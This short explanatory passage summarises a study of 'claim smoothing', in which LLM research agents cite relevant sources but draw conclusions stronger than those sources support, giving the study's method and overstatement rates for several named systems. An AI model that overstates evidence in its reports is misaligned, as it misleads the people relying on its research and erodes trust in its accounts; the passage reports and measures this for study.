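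A research agent's report can also cite relevant sources but draw a conclusion that goes too far. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They extracted the main conclusions from each report, had one agent search the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for opposing evidence, and had a judge model compare the two. In one example, a report concluded that one approach to generating images looked more promising than another, although a paper it cited had mixed results.

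Across four sets of questions, 25 to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence, compared with 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The researchers suggest that reading the cited documents more fully would help, and point out that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna was also among the systems that overstated least, so how much a system reads can't explain most of the difference.
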